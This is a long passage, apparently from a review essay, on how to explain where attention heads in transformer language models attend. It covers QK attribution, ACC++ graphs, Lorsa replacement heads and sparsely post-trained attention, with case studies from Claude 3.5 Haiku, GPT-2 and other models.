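| Model | ACC: nodes and edges | ACC++: nodes and edges | Interpretable ACC++ signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 and 639 | 85 and 154 | 63% |
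| Pythia-160M | 123 and 354 | 76 and 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 and 7,086 | 87 and 215 | 31% |

The smaller graphs agreed about as well as the larger ones with circuits that other researchers had found by patching. Removing the signals from the model barely altered the residual stream, but it changed the model's task performance much more than removing random signals did. These results suggest that many components in the ACC graphs were unnecessary.

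The last column comes from an automated test. A language model reads the texts where a signal is strongest and describes the signal, and a judge model then decides which texts fit the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts texts where it is strong significantly more often than random texts. The test is lenient, and Franco and colleagues say it is meant to distinguish signal from noise, not to measure how good a description is. More than two thirds of the signals in the largest model still failed it.

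One reason may be that singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and features need not be, so one feature may be spread over several directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), from the same group, gives some grounds for using singular vectors anyway. In a toy model, a few singular directions accounted for the attention only when the relevant features were present in the tokens. In Pythia, the attention of heads that take part in the name task generally became concentrated on fewer directions during training.

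*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rebuilds a head's query and key weights from sparse units. It reports that removing one query unit from one head shifted the head's attention to the first token, with a maximum change of 0.775 in any one attention weight. This was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and unit pair, so it shows that such units exist but doesn't show that they are common.

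ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the residual stream vectors. The vectors then carry the position information, so each head keeps a single W_QK for all distances. This works exactly if W_Q and W_K have full rank, and Franco and colleagues checked that the matrices in their models were well enough behaved.

The graphs are incomplete in two ways. If an MLP layer wrote a signal, the trace stops there, because ACC++ doesn't trace the causes of the MLP's output. Every edge also leads only to where a head attends, so the graph doesn't show where the information the head moves came from, which a fixed-pattern attribution graph does trace.

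### Coefficients for every feature pair

QK attribution and ACC++ explain one prompt at a time. In a model without rotary embeddings, each feature pair has the same coefficient on every prompt, so one could calculate all the coefficients in advance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes this for a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. Most of the paper's results concern MLP layers, and it presents the attention part as work in progress.

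The method first subtracts the average activation at each position and trains the crosscoder on what remains. Each query and key then has an average part and a part specific to the text, so every score is a sum of four terms:

- The average query with the average key shows how the head attends by position alone.
- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens the head prefers whatever the query, like the general preference for names in the aunt example.
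- The specific query with the average key is usually almost the same for all source positions, so it cancels in the softmax.
- The specific query with the specific key contains the matches between features.

This sorting is useful even without a dictionary, because the third term may be large in the raw scores but barely affect the pattern. If the first two terms account for nearly all the variation in a row, a short description of the head, like the averages and simple rules in the previous section, may be enough, and we don't need to look for matching features.

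For the fourth term, the coefficient of features k and l is (W_Q d_k) · (W_K d_l), and we multiply it by their activations on the text. The main crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 features, so each head has about 2.4 million coefficients. These are easy to store for a small model, but their number grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of a million features would need a trillion coefficients for each head, so the approach depends on most of them being small enough to ignore.

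The evidence for this is thin so far. In one example text, a single pair of active features interacted much more strongly than any other. *Interactions between crosscoder features* doesn't report how well a small set of pairs would reproduce a head's pattern, leaves normalisation aside, and doesn't yet include the OV circuit. The features may also be a weak point, since in the paper's tests on MLP layers, the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 0.9 of performance in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. One could test the approach by keeping only the strongest pairs, recomputing the softmax on new texts, and measuring how much the attention pattern changes.

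## In which tasks is choosing the position the main step?

A graph with fixed attention patterns can still be useful if the computation we want to explain happens after the heads have moved their information. If the task is to find the right place in the text, the graph leaves out the step we most want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with many prompts and called their graphs "essentially useless" for those cases. Four months later, in July 2025, Kamath and colleagues returned to several such prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used QK attributions and head loadings to trace why the heads attended where they did.

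### Repeating a name

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The fixed-pattern graph has strong edges from features at the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they would look the same whatever had made the heads attend to the first "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that the result could be seen as a regression, since the older account of induction heads at least includes the match between the current "Aunt" and the word before "Sally".

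Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally". The scores of these heads are higher for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. So the scores depend on what kind of person the name belongs to, as well as on the match with the current token that the textbook account describes.

The steering experiment described earlier, in which the model stopped repeating a name, tested this on the same prompt. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles, and Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". It could evidently still predict that an aunt's name should follow, and had lost only the information about which name.

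In the other half of induction, the model moves information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Most of the edges between these two positions connect a feature for "Aunt" to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong edges pass through the same few heads. In these heads, features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The heads act as previous-token heads here, but the words themselves also contribute to their attention scores. The steering experiment tested the match at the second "Aunt", not this earlier step.

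Luger and colleagues later found other heads in Haiku that do induction on looser matches. Some match a word with its translation or antonym, and others match "aunt" with "uncle".

### Multiple choice

In another prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the fixed-pattern graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature at the correct option that is active on tokens following "(b)", and partly from the token "B" itself. But the prompt also contains an "A" and a "C", and the graph doesn't show why the model copied "B" instead.

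By searching manually, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and their interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed at a mechanism, which Kamath and colleagues set out as follows:

1. A head copies the label "B" to the position of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
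3. At the final position, a query feature matches the "correct answer" feature. The head attends to "1945" and copies the label from there.
4. The copied label leads later heads to attend to the token "B" itself.

The fixed-pattern graph could not show whether this guess was right, because steps 3 and 4 concern where heads attend. Kamath and colleagues then found a fairly small group of heads carrying the relevant edges. Part of these heads' attention score comes from combining the constant query-side bias with the "correct answer" features, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Luger and colleagues describe the query feature responsible as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question".

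Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by moving the "correct answer" feature from one option to another. They reduced it at option B, on the key side, and in two further experiments also added it at option A or option C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength, and they regard the mechanism as validated. However, each intervention covered every token from the start of one answer's content to the start of the next, which for option B includes the label "(C)". The results therefore support the claim that the feature attracts attention to an option, but don't show that the heads read it specifically at "1945".

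We also don't know how the feature gets there. According to the graph, the feature depends on features at "1945" that connect the year to the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions. They can explain how Haiku finds the option that its earlier layers have marked as correct, but not how those layers linked 1945 to the question.

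The account also can't cover every multiple-choice prompt. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, points out that the options sometimes come before the question. The model can't use later text when it processes an option, so in those prompts no feature at an option could mark it as correct. Similarly, if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, no feature at the first hand could mark it as the winner, because the second hand comes later.

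The post also tests three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question that it answered well whether the question or the options came first. For instance, the 70-billion-parameter model got 98.6% of a set of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For each order, the post lists the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. The post concludes that these models mainly use some mechanism other than a "correct answer" feature.

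The theoretical argument is convincing, but the experiment is inconclusive. A head's direct effect depends on what it moves once it attends, so a list of direct effects can't show why it attended. According to the post, the two circuits might use the same heads. Those heads could respond to a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first, but compare the question with the content of each option when the question comes last. Testing whether they do would require comparing what causes the attention scores in the two formats.

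Independent evidence suggests that attention matters for this task in other models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find where models select an answer symbol, and traced the selection to the attention mechanisms of a few middle layers.

### Checking a statement

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if we change "yellow" to "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this.

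They traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active on only one of the two prompts. Both received strong input from the token "banana", through features for bananas and some generic features for nouns. These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. With fixed patterns, we would therefore conclude that "banana" leads to "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other, without learning why.

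The difference was in which heads carried the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The yellow and banana features together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while the red and banana features do the reverse. The two groups produce different outputs when they attend, so the model's answer depends on which heads attend.

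An example with two heads and invented numbers shows why a fixed pattern misses this. Suppose each head can attend either to "banana" or to a sink whose score and value are both 0. If both heads attended fully to "banana", the concordance head would raise "Yes" relative to "No" by 2, and the discordance head would lower it by 2.

| | Score of "banana" | Weight on "banana" | Contribution to "Yes" over "No" |
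|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow: concordance head | ln 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Yellow: discordance head | −ln 9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Red: concordance head | −ln 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Red: discordance head | ln 9 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

The total is 1.6 for yellow and −1.6 for red, although the values are the same for both. If we replaced yellow with red but kept the attention weights recorded for yellow, the total would stay at 1.6 and we would predict "Yes". We would attribute none of the prediction to the colour, because in these heads it affects only the query.

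Kamath and colleagues made this replacement in the real model and let the attention patterns change in response. On the yellow prompt, they reduced one feature for yellow and added one for red, but only in the query-side input to the two groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate intervention strengths.

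Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also flip the answer, though scaling several worked better. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes in scale than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest this may be because a "Yes" requires several concordance heads to detect matches for different aspects of the statement, while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

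The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". At "23", the model has a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, as 18 and 23 are. In the concordance heads, this feature raises the score of a "5" as the second addend and lowers the score of a "6", and it does the opposite in the discordance heads. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model calculated the sum before comparing it.

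Some evidence for the two groups doesn't depend on trained features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, so, roughly, similar content at the two positions raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. It is unclear which other properties these heads can check, and exactly what information their OV circuits convert into the result of the check.

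### Finding an opposite

When prompted in French with 'The opposite of "small" is', Haiku answers "grand", meaning "big". The fixed-pattern graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. Kamath and colleagues had suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but the graph did not confirm this or show why such heads would be active on this prompt.

Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries the small-to-large edges. Query-side features for the idea of an opposite help direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited these features, the prediction of "grand" fell sharply, and Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting key-side features for adjectives had a similar but weaker effect.

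The synonyms suggest that the intervention left the idea of smallness intact and only stopped the model from reversing it. Attention therefore seems to work partly as a switch here. The OV circuits can turn small into large, and the attention scores determine whether they do. Finding "petit" is probably the easier part, since it is the only adjective the prompt could refer to.

### Choosing between two names

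Research on other models supports the idea that some tasks depend mainly on where heads attend. The best-known example is the name task from the first section, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 Small and called it indirect object identification. It found "Name Mover" heads near the end of the model, which attend to a name and copy it. With fixed patterns, the explanation would be only that the model predicts "Mary" because these heads attended to "Mary".

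To find out why, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal that one component sends to another along a chosen path. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries and recomputed the Name Movers' attention. Four heads had a large effect. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads because they reduce attention to the subject, "John". Patching all four at once made the Name Movers stop attending selectively to "Mary".

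The Name Movers attend most to "Mary" largely because a signal from the S-Inhibition Heads lowers the score of "John". This signal depends on earlier heads, which detect that "John" occurs twice.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They argue that part of it is a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options, which makes the result relevant beyond sentences with indirect objects.

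But even when the same head selects the name, the signals that cause the selection can change with the prompt. Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ separately to many prompts and compared the resulting graphs. In GPT-2 Small, the graphs formed two clear clusters, according to whether the answer came first or second in the opening pair of names. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Movers, received very different signals in the two clusters.

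In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and the Name Mover matches the two. This can't work for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, "Justin", is the first name. The signals there seem to be more general cues about parallel structures and repeated elements. Franco and colleagues caution that these automated descriptions are suggestive but not conclusive.

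The grouping also differed between models. In Pythia-160M, the graphs clustered more by sentence wording than by name order. In a multilingual model, they clustered first by name order and then by language, so the model uses partly different signals in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. A fixed-pattern analysis of the Name Movers would give much the same result for all these prompts, which is that the heads copy the name they attend to.

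### Finding the other half of a pair

Another well-studied task is entity binding, in which a model has to connect items that belong together. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to find the name that goes with "pie". Earlier studies concluded that models do this mostly by position, identifying that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieving the name from that pair.

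*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this account against two alternatives. In a lexical mechanism, the model looks for the item bound to the word in the question. In a reflexive mechanism, the model first obtains a pointer to the answer and then uses it to find the answer word. Causal attention can make the pointer necessary. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the position of "Tim" can't contain information about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a name already marked with "tea".

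To separate the three mechanisms, they took a vector from one prompt and inserted it into another. Suppose the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream vector at the last position from the second prompt to the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The three mechanisms then predict different answers:

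| What the copied vector would contain | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |

With 20 groups of items in the prompt, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, only about 20% of its responses matched the positional answer. Many of the others came from nearby groups, so the positional signal seems to be blurred there. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and compensated for this. A model combining all three mechanisms predicted the distribution of next tokens with 95% agreement, and the pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

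Earlier studies that found good evidence for a purely positional account mostly used two or three pairs. Every pair in such a short list is at or near an end, where selecting by position works well, so a short prompt can make the selection look simpler than it is.

This experiment changes the information later heads use to compute their queries, but it doesn't measure their attention. Lee and colleagues measured attention in their experiment on objects in boxes. Exchanging only the order component or only the identity component of the keys moved some of the attention, but less than exchanging both. In one example, the order component partly favoured one wrong box and the identity component another. Such mistakes are easy to miss in the attention weights because little sign of them remains after the softmax.

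### Acronyms and sums

By contrast, the fixed-pattern graph explains a good deal about the acronym prompt from *Circuit Tracing*, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph contains paths from each of the last three words to its initial, as well as features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which combine the letters. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that it already has its "N".

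Ameisen and colleagues tested these steps by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced "say DA_". These results support the idea that the model builds the acronym as the graph shows. The attention patterns were again held fixed, so the experiments didn't test how the heads found the words.

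The graph also doesn't explain the role of "National". The model has to skip that word and start with "Digital", which may be a matter of choosing positions, like the other cases in this section. If so, the graph is useful but omits a selection that the task requires. One could test this by replacing "National" with a word that begins with another letter, once with fixed patterns and once with recomputed ones.

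Addition is a clearer case of a task where the model has to produce the answer. When Haiku completes "36+59=" with "95", the fixed-pattern graph shows separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer "98", which keeps the tens digit but ends as if the model had added 9 and 9. The heads only have to move information about the two numbers to the "=", where the features compute the sum. When Haiku checks a given sum, as in "18+5=23?", the heads themselves seem to make the comparison, so two prompts about addition can require different methods of analysis.

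### Selecting what is already there

In the Aunt Sally, multiple-choice, name and binding tasks, the prompt already contains the possible answers. The heads could copy any of them, so the main step is choosing which one. For example, if we keep the four pairs in the binding prompt but ask about Joe instead of Tim, the right answer changes from "tea" to "jam". Both words were already in the prompt, so the new question changes only which one the heads should attend to.

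The banana and antonym prompts fit this description less well. "Grand" appears nowhere in the French prompt, and the heads that check a statement don't copy the word "Yes" from the instructions. But these heads can still write only a limited set of things, such as a sign that a property is plausible or the opposite of an adjective, and their attention scores determine which one they write. The answer in all these tasks depends mainly on a comparison between the query and the keys, whereas in the acronym and addition tasks the model has to build the answer from the information the heads deliver.

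Most tasks probably involve both choosing a position and other computation. To answer the question about the war, Haiku has to link the war to a year before any head can find the correct option. A question's format is therefore only a rough guide to whether holding attention patterns fixed will be informative.

We also can't tell from this research how common such tasks are. The most detailed evidence comes from a handful of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were not chosen at random. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on cases where attention was not central, which makes the problem look rarer than it may be. Kamath and colleagues chose cases that fixed patterns had failed to explain, which makes it look more common. They also label heads by their role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect the heads to have only that role elsewhere. The binding experiments cover more models and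 tasks, but they use lists and questions designed to require retrieval.

A better estimate would need a random sample of ordinary text. For each prediction, researchers could take the heads that affect it most and replace only their queries with those from a similar text that has a different answer. The share of predictions that changed would estimate how often these heads' choice of position determines the output, though it could be too low because later heads could compensate.

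## Can attention be rebuilt so that less of it needs explaining?

QK attribution works on a model's trained heads as they are, even when one head has several functions or several heads share one function. Two other strategies simplify the attention first. One trains a replacement for each attention layer, built from many small heads that are easier to describe individually. The other retrains the model itself until its heads attend to very few positions. Both make attention easier to explain, but the explanation may no longer apply to the original model.

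### Many small heads in place of a few large ones

Transcoders simplify only the MLP layers, and researchers have looked for a similar way to simplify attention. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes training a wide layer of many heads to imitate one attention layer, with a penalty that favoured low-rank QK and OV circuits. Some of the new heads performed induction and others implemented single skip-trigrams. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the team turned to simpler experiments because of problems with training.

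Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University introduced in April 2025, simplifies only the OV circuit. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, each Lorsa head reads a single direction w_v from the residual stream and writes a single direction w_o. Its activation at query position i is one number,

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j),

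and the head adds z_i w_o to the stream. Only the K heads with the largest activations at a position contribute there. Training minimises the mean squared error between Lorsa's output and the original layer's output, given the same input.

Each term in the sum is one source's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value. The researchers plot these terms as a "z pattern", which is much like a value-weighted attention pattern.

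Lorsa's QK circuits are hardly simpler than those of the original heads. Shortening the queries and keys raised the error sharply, so the researchers kept the original length. In the small model Pythia-160M, a Lorsa head needs 98,304 parameters to compute its attention pattern but only 1,536 to move information. To save parameters, Lorsa heads share query and key weights, and therefore an attention pattern, in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.

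| Attention layer | Heads | Different patterns | Heads active per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, original | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.25 million |
| Pythia-160M, Lorsa | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 | 18 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 32 | 32 | 32 | 64 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 | 512 million |

A group of 64 Lorsa heads with a shared pattern is nearly the same as one ordinary head, except that most of its 64 output directions are inactive at any given position. So to explain why heads attend where they do, we have to account for eight times as many patterns with Lorsa, which helps only if each pattern is simpler. The Lorsa paper lists the shared patterns as a significant limitation, because it is unclear whether we can understand the heads in a group independently.

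### What the small heads do

Many Lorsa heads perform narrow versions of known functions. One Lorsa head for Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". On the query side, the features that most affect its pattern indicate that the current token is some word X, such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, they indicate that the current token is "you" and the previous one was X. Its output comes almost equally from two of Pythia's original heads, both of which do induction. The version published in 2026 also describes heads that do induction on characters within a token.

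This narrowness comes partly from the design. A head that writes only one direction can't copy arbitrary tokens, so Lorsa has to split induction into many heads, even if it is one function in the original model. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural number of OV dimensions for attentional functions but found a continuous spread. One dimension is therefore a convenient choice, and we shouldn't take the number of Lorsa heads as the number of functions in the model.

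For "36+62=", the researchers found six heads in Llama-3.1-8B that move information about the two numbers to the last position. Three respond to the first number. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The other three heads identify 62 in the same way. Each head moves only a partial description of a number, so the later layers have to combine these descriptions.

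To compare interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each Lorsa head from its strongest examples and then use the description to predict the head's behaviour on other texts. They did the same for features from sparse autoencoders trained on the attention outputs of Pythia-160M. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. By this test, Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

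In one set of tests, Lorsa left between 11.2% and 12.4% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. Its error is generally higher than an autoencoder's, as expected, because an autoencoder receives the output it has to rebuild. The two methods' errors also tend to be large on the same tokens and to point in similar directions, so both may be missing the same content. Most Lorsa heads are inactive, which is another unsolved problem.

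### Complete replacement models

Lorsa and transcoders can be used together, with Lorsa replacing the attention layers and transcoders replacing the MLP layers. The Lorsa researchers first tried this on a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of the induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. OpenMOSS later built what it calls complete replacement models for larger networks. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that users of Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, could generate graphs from such a model of Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, these graphs have two kinds of feature nodes, one for transcoder features and one for Lorsa heads.

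In a fixed-pattern graph, the edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally" doesn't show which heads carried the information or in which layer. In a graph from a complete replacement model, a Lorsa node can appear between the two. We can then see the layer where the information moved, look at other texts where the same Lorsa head is active, and read from its z pattern which tokens contributed.

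The graphs also provide what Neuronpedia calls QK tracing, which lists the query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa node's attention, individually and in pairs. The individual contributions appear to correspond to the row and column totals in the "Aunt Mary Sue" table, and the pairwise contributions to its cells. Like QK attribution, these lists explain the scores but not the pattern itself.

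Adding nodes for attention isn't enough to explain where heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues combined autoencoders on attention outputs with cross-layer transcoders and found the graphs only moderately easier to interpret, because the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess. The new features also have no queries or keys of their own, so they can't explain an attention pattern. Lorsa heads have both, which is their main advantage as nodes.

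We can't yet say how faithful the Qwen3-1.7B graphs are, because neither Neuronpedia nor Lin and colleagues report a reconstruction error or a replacement score for them. Zhuo and colleagues define the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the token embeddings to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. This matters because every layer now contains two approximations, so errors could accumulate as they did in the two options that Kamath and colleagues rejected.

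### Whose attention does a replacement explain?

A replacement could reconstruct the original head's output perfectly and still attend to different positions. In our two-source example, the original head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to values of 2 and −2, and adds 1 to the logit. A replacement could add the same 1 by attending only to source 1 and reading a value of 1 there. If we removed the value at source 2, the original head would add 1.5 and the replacement would still add 1. Training on many texts would normally expose this difference, unless the values at the two sources always varied together.

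A graph with fixed patterns uses the original model's attention patterns, while a graph with Lorsa nodes uses patterns that Lorsa computes from its own query and key weights. QK tracing in a Lorsa graph therefore explains why a Lorsa head attends somewhere, not why the original model does. Error terms can restore the original layer's output on a given prompt, but they don't make Lorsa's patterns match the original ones.

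The evidence that Lorsa resembles the original heads comes mainly from their outputs. The researchers calculated how much of each Lorsa head's output in Pythia-160M came from each original head, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for over 90% of the output:

- About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head.
- About a quarter needed two.
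- The remaining quarter needed three or more.

By this count, half of the Lorsa heads combine several original heads, although elsewhere the paper gives the share as about 25%. The results suggest where each Lorsa head's function is located in the original layer, but they don't show that the original heads' attention patterns have the same causes as the Lorsa heads' patterns.

Another test varied the starting values of Lorsa's query and key weights. Starting from random weights left 11.3% of the variance unexplained, and starting from the original model's weights left 11.2%. Keeping the original weights fixed throughout training left 12.4%. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original weights don't contain. But keeping those weights fixed increases the unexplained variance by only about one percentage point. That seems worthwhile for someone who wants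 to explain the original model's patterns, because every pattern in the replacement would then be one that the original model computes.

Jermyn and colleagues went further in this direction with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions. Kamath and colleagues used such features in one of the options they tried. Each feature's attention pattern is a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues take this as evidence for attention superposition. But because a multitoken transcoder takes its patterns from the original heads, it can't explain how those patterns form.

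Similar doubts apply to replacements for MLP layers. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire reproduced circuit tracing on a simple known mechanism. The results are evidence that the method can find structure in a model, but they also suggest that replacement models may divide up a computation differently from the original model. If QK tracing attributes a Lorsa head's attention to a feature, we can check this directly by removing the feature from the original model, letting all attention patterns change, and seeing whether the corresponding original heads attend elsewhere.

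### Training a model to attend to fewer positions

Changing the model itself avoids the need for a stand-in. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes a small demonstration with two four-layer transformers, each with one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct sums in the examples shown. The ordinary model spread information over all the positions, and its patterns were hard to interpret. Training penalised the other model for each position it attended to. In that model's first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits that had to be added to produce it, and the second layer attended to a carried digit only when there was one.

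For language models, they apply the penalty after ordinary training, a method they call sparse post-training. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they add a gate to each attention edge, meaning each pair of query and source positions in a head. The head's output becomes

o_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij W_OV x_j,

where the gate G_ij is either 1 or 0. During training it is open, with a value of 1, with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ is the sigmoid function. The gate uses the same queries and keys as the attention score, so the new model can start from the old model's weights.

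Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss on ordinary text stays at or below a target τ. The objective is

max over λ > 0, min over the weights: (expected open gates) + λ (loss − τ).

λ falls when the loss is below the target, making the pressure to close gates relatively stronger, and rises when the loss is too high, so the model can recover. This means the penalty strength doesn't have to be chosen by hand. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

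Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B:

| | Original loss | Target loss | Attention edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with perplexity about 2% higher than the original's for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. The sparse OLMo largely kept the original's performance on standard benchmarks. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so a head in the sparse model attends to no more than about 0.14 positions per query on average, and most heads move no information at most positions.

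The gates also remove one cause of attention sinks. After gating, the weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move can close its gates instead of attending to the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start token is close to zero from layer 5 onward, while it remains high in the ordinary model.

However, a source with a closed gate can still affect the weight on another source, because the softmax runs over all positions. GPT-2's heads also divide q_i · k_j by 8 before the softmax but not in the gate. Suppose q_i · k_j is 8 for one source and −8 for 30 others. The gate is almost certain to be open for the first source and closed for the others, but the softmax uses scores of 1 and −1 and gives the open source a weight of 0.2. If the product for the other 30 fell to −16, their gates would stay closed, yet the weight on the open source would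 double to 0.4. The share of open edges therefore measures how many sources information moves from, but understates how many sources affect the pattern.

### Smaller circuits in the sparse model

Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads by their importance to a task, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across the tasks they tried on both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

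They also compared attribution graphs for the two GPT-2 models, using a separately trained cross-layer transcoder for each. They measured how much of a graph edge depends on a head by calculating the edge with and without the paths through that head and taking the difference. Unlike the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues, this method works for edges that span many layers. However, the differences for separate heads can overlap, because a path through two heads counts towards both.

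In ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (one head attending from one position to another) and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90% of the cumulative attribution for an edge. The gap between the ratios means that more of the saving comes from heads attending to fewer positions than from fewer heads taking part. Closed edges have an attribution of exactly zero when the pattern is fixed, so the software can skip them, which cut the time for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

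These ratios don't completely isolate the effect of sparse attention, because each model has its own transcoder and the graphs therefore contain different features and edges. But both transcoders had replacement scores above 80%, so error nodes probably don't explain the whole difference.

### From large to small

The case study uses the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which the model completes with "small". The graph for the sparse GPT-2 has a replacement score of 0.82 and contains 82 features after pruning. Most of them fall into four groups: opposition, size, text inside quotation marks or brackets, and the prediction of "small". The size features at "large" have direct edges to "small".

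Five heads in the later layers carry 80% of these edges. All five attend from the last position to "large" and write directly to the final residual stream, so they work in parallel and we can interpret each one separately. In ordinary GPT-2, the same analysis gives more than 40 heads.

Draye and colleagues report that the queries of the five heads depend mainly on the features for quoted or bracketed text, and the keys on the features for size and opposition. The features for opposition are active mainly at the word "opposite", so an earlier head has to move information about them to "large" before they can affect the key there. This is K-composition. The five heads thus attend to "large" because it has been marked as the word to reverse, and their OV circuits turn large into small.

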